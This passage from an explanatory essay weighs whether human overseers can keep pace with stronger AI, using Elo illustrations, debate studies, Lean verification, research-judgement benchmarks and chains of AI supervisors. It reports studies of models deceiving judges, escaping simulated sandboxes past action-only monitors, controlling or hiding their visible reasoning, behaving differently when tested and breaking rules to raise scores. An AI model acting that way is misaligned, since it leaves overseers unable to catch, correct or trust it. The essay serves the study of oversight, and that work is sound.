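The overseer improves every year, but she still goes from succeeding most of the time to failing most of the time. Gaining 20 points a year instead of 10 would raise her chance of success in the fifth year only from 12% to 15%. Even 10 points a year may be optimistic for a whole generation, given the falling PISA scores.

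The task matters much more. The rating measures skill at this game, not general ability, and a task can favour one side. The next table compares the same overseer in three situations. In the second, a good tool makes errors easier to find and adds 400 points to her rating. In the third, more capable AI systems are no better at getting past her.

| Year | Original example | Tool worth 400 points | AI gains nothing in this game |
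|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 95% | 64% |
| 5 | 12% | 57% | 70% |
| 10 | 1% | 9% | 76% |

A tool that gives the overseer a head start keeps her ahead of the AI for several more years, but she eventually falls behind. She stays ahead permanently only if greater capability stops giving the AI an advantage in the game.

Engels and colleagues studied debates in which two AIs argued opposite answers to a question for three rounds, and a judge read the transcript and chose a winner. On one set of questions, more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge, while more capable judges chose the right answer more often. Two other sets showed a similar pattern, but on a fourth, greater capability helped neither debaters nor judges much. The researchers suggest that an overseer could therefore remain effective against very persuasive systems.

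All the players, including the judges, were AI models, so the study does not show how well people would do. The debate result depended on better judges, and human judges are not replaced by more capable ones every few months. If debate worked this way with people, a person whose skill stayed the same would at least not fall behind. The other games were less encouraging. In one, greater capability helped the AI trying to evade oversight more than it helped the overseer.

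The games were also simple, and the researchers told the models to deceive instead of studying models that did so without being told. The formula is best used to see which changes matter, not to predict when oversight will fail.

### When a weaker checker is enough

Checking an answer is sometimes far easier than finding it. A person who could never solve a hard sudoku can check a finished one in a minute. Mathematics takes this much further. An AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called a kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules, regardless of how the proof was found. If the kernel works correctly, a brilliant AI system is no more likely than a mediocre one to get a false step past it.

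But the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the theorem as written. Someone still has to judge whether the theorem states what people meant.

Suppose a bank wants proof that its payment software never lets a customer's balance fall below zero. An AI system writes the theorem and proves it, and Lean's kernel accepts the proof. But the theorem defines the balance as a "natural number", a type with no negative values, in which subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. The theorem is therefore true of any payment software, including software that lets customers spend money they do not have, so the valid proof gives the bank no protection.

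To catch this, an overseer needs to read the statement being proved, which is perhaps a few lines long, know what the bank wanted, and understand how Lean treats subtraction. She does not need to follow the proof, which could be thousands of lines long. Her job is far smaller than checking the software herself, but all of it takes evaluative skill, and an AI system that helps her could make the same mistake.

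Automatic checks also help explain why AI has improved unevenly. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. The method has produced large gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

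AI is improving fastest where people can most easily automate the checking, which is partly good news for oversight. But a program can pass its tests and still have a fault that nobody tested for. And people will still have to judge many decisions themselves, such as whom to hire, because there is no formal definition of success that everyone would accept.

### Where human judgement still leads

Experts are still better than AI at some of this harder-to-check work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. The test kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the two scores were far apart. *TASTE* estimates that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice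 in these pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the others did about as well as guessing.

Newer models did no better in a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November 2026, where two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, small differences between models mean little, but the gap between 60% and 77% is larger than the margin of error of about 10 points.

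TASTE measures agreement with experts, not correctness. The researchers' initial scores agreed only 53% of the time. Much of their consistency therefore came from discussion and from leaving out the harder cases. Fable 5 also scored higher, at 69%, when the two proposals addressed different questions. The test is evidence that people have an advantage over AI in judging safety research, but not that they are especially good at it.

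Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, a serious fault in a system meant to judge others' work. However, these results reflect one employer's standards, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

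Other tests have found similar weaknesses. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that in a test on political economy, the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Jaffe and Sherburn also noticed that the strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation.

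This last habit is easy to teach, and a future model could well learn it. The people who outperformed AI in these tests were also specialists with years of practice, not people who had grown up with AI. An overseer who relies on better judgement could lose that advantage over AI while she is still training, as people largely lost their lead on ARC-AGI-3 within eight months.

### Losing sight of the reasoning

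An overseer can become less effective without losing any skill if she can see less of what the AI system is doing. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. This "chain of thought" gives people and automated monitors a chance to notice a bad plan before the model acts on it.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that models' visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable source of evidence. Leading models increasingly solve hard problems without it, and they are better at controlling what it shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. Other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

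These tests show what models can do when told to, not that they hide their reasoning in ordinary use. But the underlying ability has grown faster than some researchers expected. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that, without writing out its reasoning, the model can do tasks that take people roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The estimate is rough because GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the test tasks.

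The institute had warned of this in May. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* and identified more than twenty ways oversight could become harder. For example, future systems might store their memories in a form people can't read, or reason without writing out their steps. Some models can already detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, which makes audits less reliable.

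UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that existing methods mostly still work and that developers can take steps to preserve them. The experts disagreed about how likely some of the changes are, including whether hidden reasoning will replace text. Much therefore depends on how companies design their systems. In the Elo example, the overseer gets a head start if the company keeps its model's reasoning readable and loses it if the company doesn't, regardless of how well the overseer was educated.

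### Will people become the controllers of AI?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are optimistic that people can control AI without matching its abilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI systems and specifying their tasks. They compare this to industrialisation, when machines took over much of the physical labour and people moved to operating them.

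A crane operator is much weaker than the crane but controls it through levers, load limits and an emergency stop. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want organisations to control AI with audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs, rather than rely only on a person to approve each decision. An AI agent without access to a company's bank account can't empty it, however clever the agent is, as long as the restriction holds.

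Naam's data from OpenAI and Google and Epoch's results both fit Kapoor and Narayanan's view that real work is harder to automate than tests suggest. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised models fall short on open-ended tasks. If he and Narayanan are right about the pace of change, a hospital may have years to train its staff and test its safeguards before it relies on a new system.

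Slow adoption elsewhere doesn't give the engineers at a leading AI company that time, because they work with the newest models before anyone else does. METR's findings also suggest that their employer's research is speeding up. The comparison with cranes is limited too, because a crane operator can see whether the load is in the right place, but an AI overseer may not be able to tell whether an answer is right.

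Even where change is slow, people need practice, time and authority to control AI. Bainbridge described how people who only watch an automatic system lose the skills they need to take over. Employers have often failed to provide this support even for a few controllers, and they will have to provide it for many more if half of all workers become controllers of AI.

### Can trusted AI systems supervise stronger ones?

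Another plan is to let AI do most of the supervising. People would first make sure they can trust a fairly weak AI system. That system would supervise a slightly stronger one until people could trust that one too, and the stronger one would then supervise the next. Human skill would not have to keep pace with the strongest system, because each supervisor would be only slightly weaker than the system it supervised.

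The chain fails if any link fails. If three links each work 90% of the time and fail independently, the whole chain works about 73% of the time. Adding links makes each gap smaller but creates more places where the chain can break.

The Elo formula shows when the trade-off is worthwhile. Suppose the strongest AI is 400 points more capable than the first trusted system. These figures are again illustrative:

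| Links in the chain | Task favours neither side | Task favours the overseer by 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

When the task favours neither side, adding links to the chain of oversight makes oversight worse. When the task favours the overseer, a second link helps, but four links work less well than two. If a task is hard to oversee, adding links can't make up for that, however many there are.

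Engels and colleagues used their game results to estimate the best success rate across a gap of 400 points. For debate it was 51.7%, barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing between two answers. For the other games it was between about 9% and 14%. These estimates come from simple games and models that are now old, so they are weak evidence of how often a well-designed system would succeed today. But they are a good reason not to assume that a chain will work just because each gap is small.

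AI supervisors are cheap, don't get bored and can read far more than a person can. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, an AI auditor read the full record after each run and looked for submissions that had got their scores by breaking the rules. The researchers then checked every submission it flagged. This is a sensible way to save human time, but people who check only what an AI auditor flags won't find what it misses.

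The plan also changes what human overseers need to know. They would read fewer outputs and spend more time deciding whether the first trusted system deserves that trust, and whether each new link works. This work is AI safety research, which models were bad at judging in TASTE, and it becomes harder if models can tell when they are being tested. So the plan would require fewer skilled people, but those few would have a harder job, and their mistakes would affect everything further up the chain.

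### Could people become more intelligent?

Some people want to narrow the gap by raising human intelligence biologically. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the world should stop building ever more powerful AI, and they have suggested that more intelligent people might be able to work out how to make it safe.

The most developed method is embryo selection, in which parents who use IVF choose among their embryos using genetic predictions. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence would, on average, score only about 2.5 IQ points higher than a typical one. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had estimated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos could add about 11.5 points if the predictions became much more accurate. That would take an average person to about the 78th percentile.

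Embryo selection would also take a long time. A child born from an embryo selected in 2027 would finish university in about 2050. Gene editing might eventually have larger effects, but researchers would want to see how the first edited children developed before many parents used it, which could add another decade or two. Treatments for adults would be quicker if they worked, but nobody has shown that gene editing or a brain implant can make a healthy adult more intelligent.

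Biological enhancement therefore makes sense as a way to prepare overseers only if AI development stops or slows dramatically for decades, as Yudkowsky and Soares want. Otherwise, its benefits would arrive far too late for today's systems and would soon be overtaken. In the first Elo example, a treatment that immediately raised the overseer's rating by 200 points would delay her decline by a little over two years.
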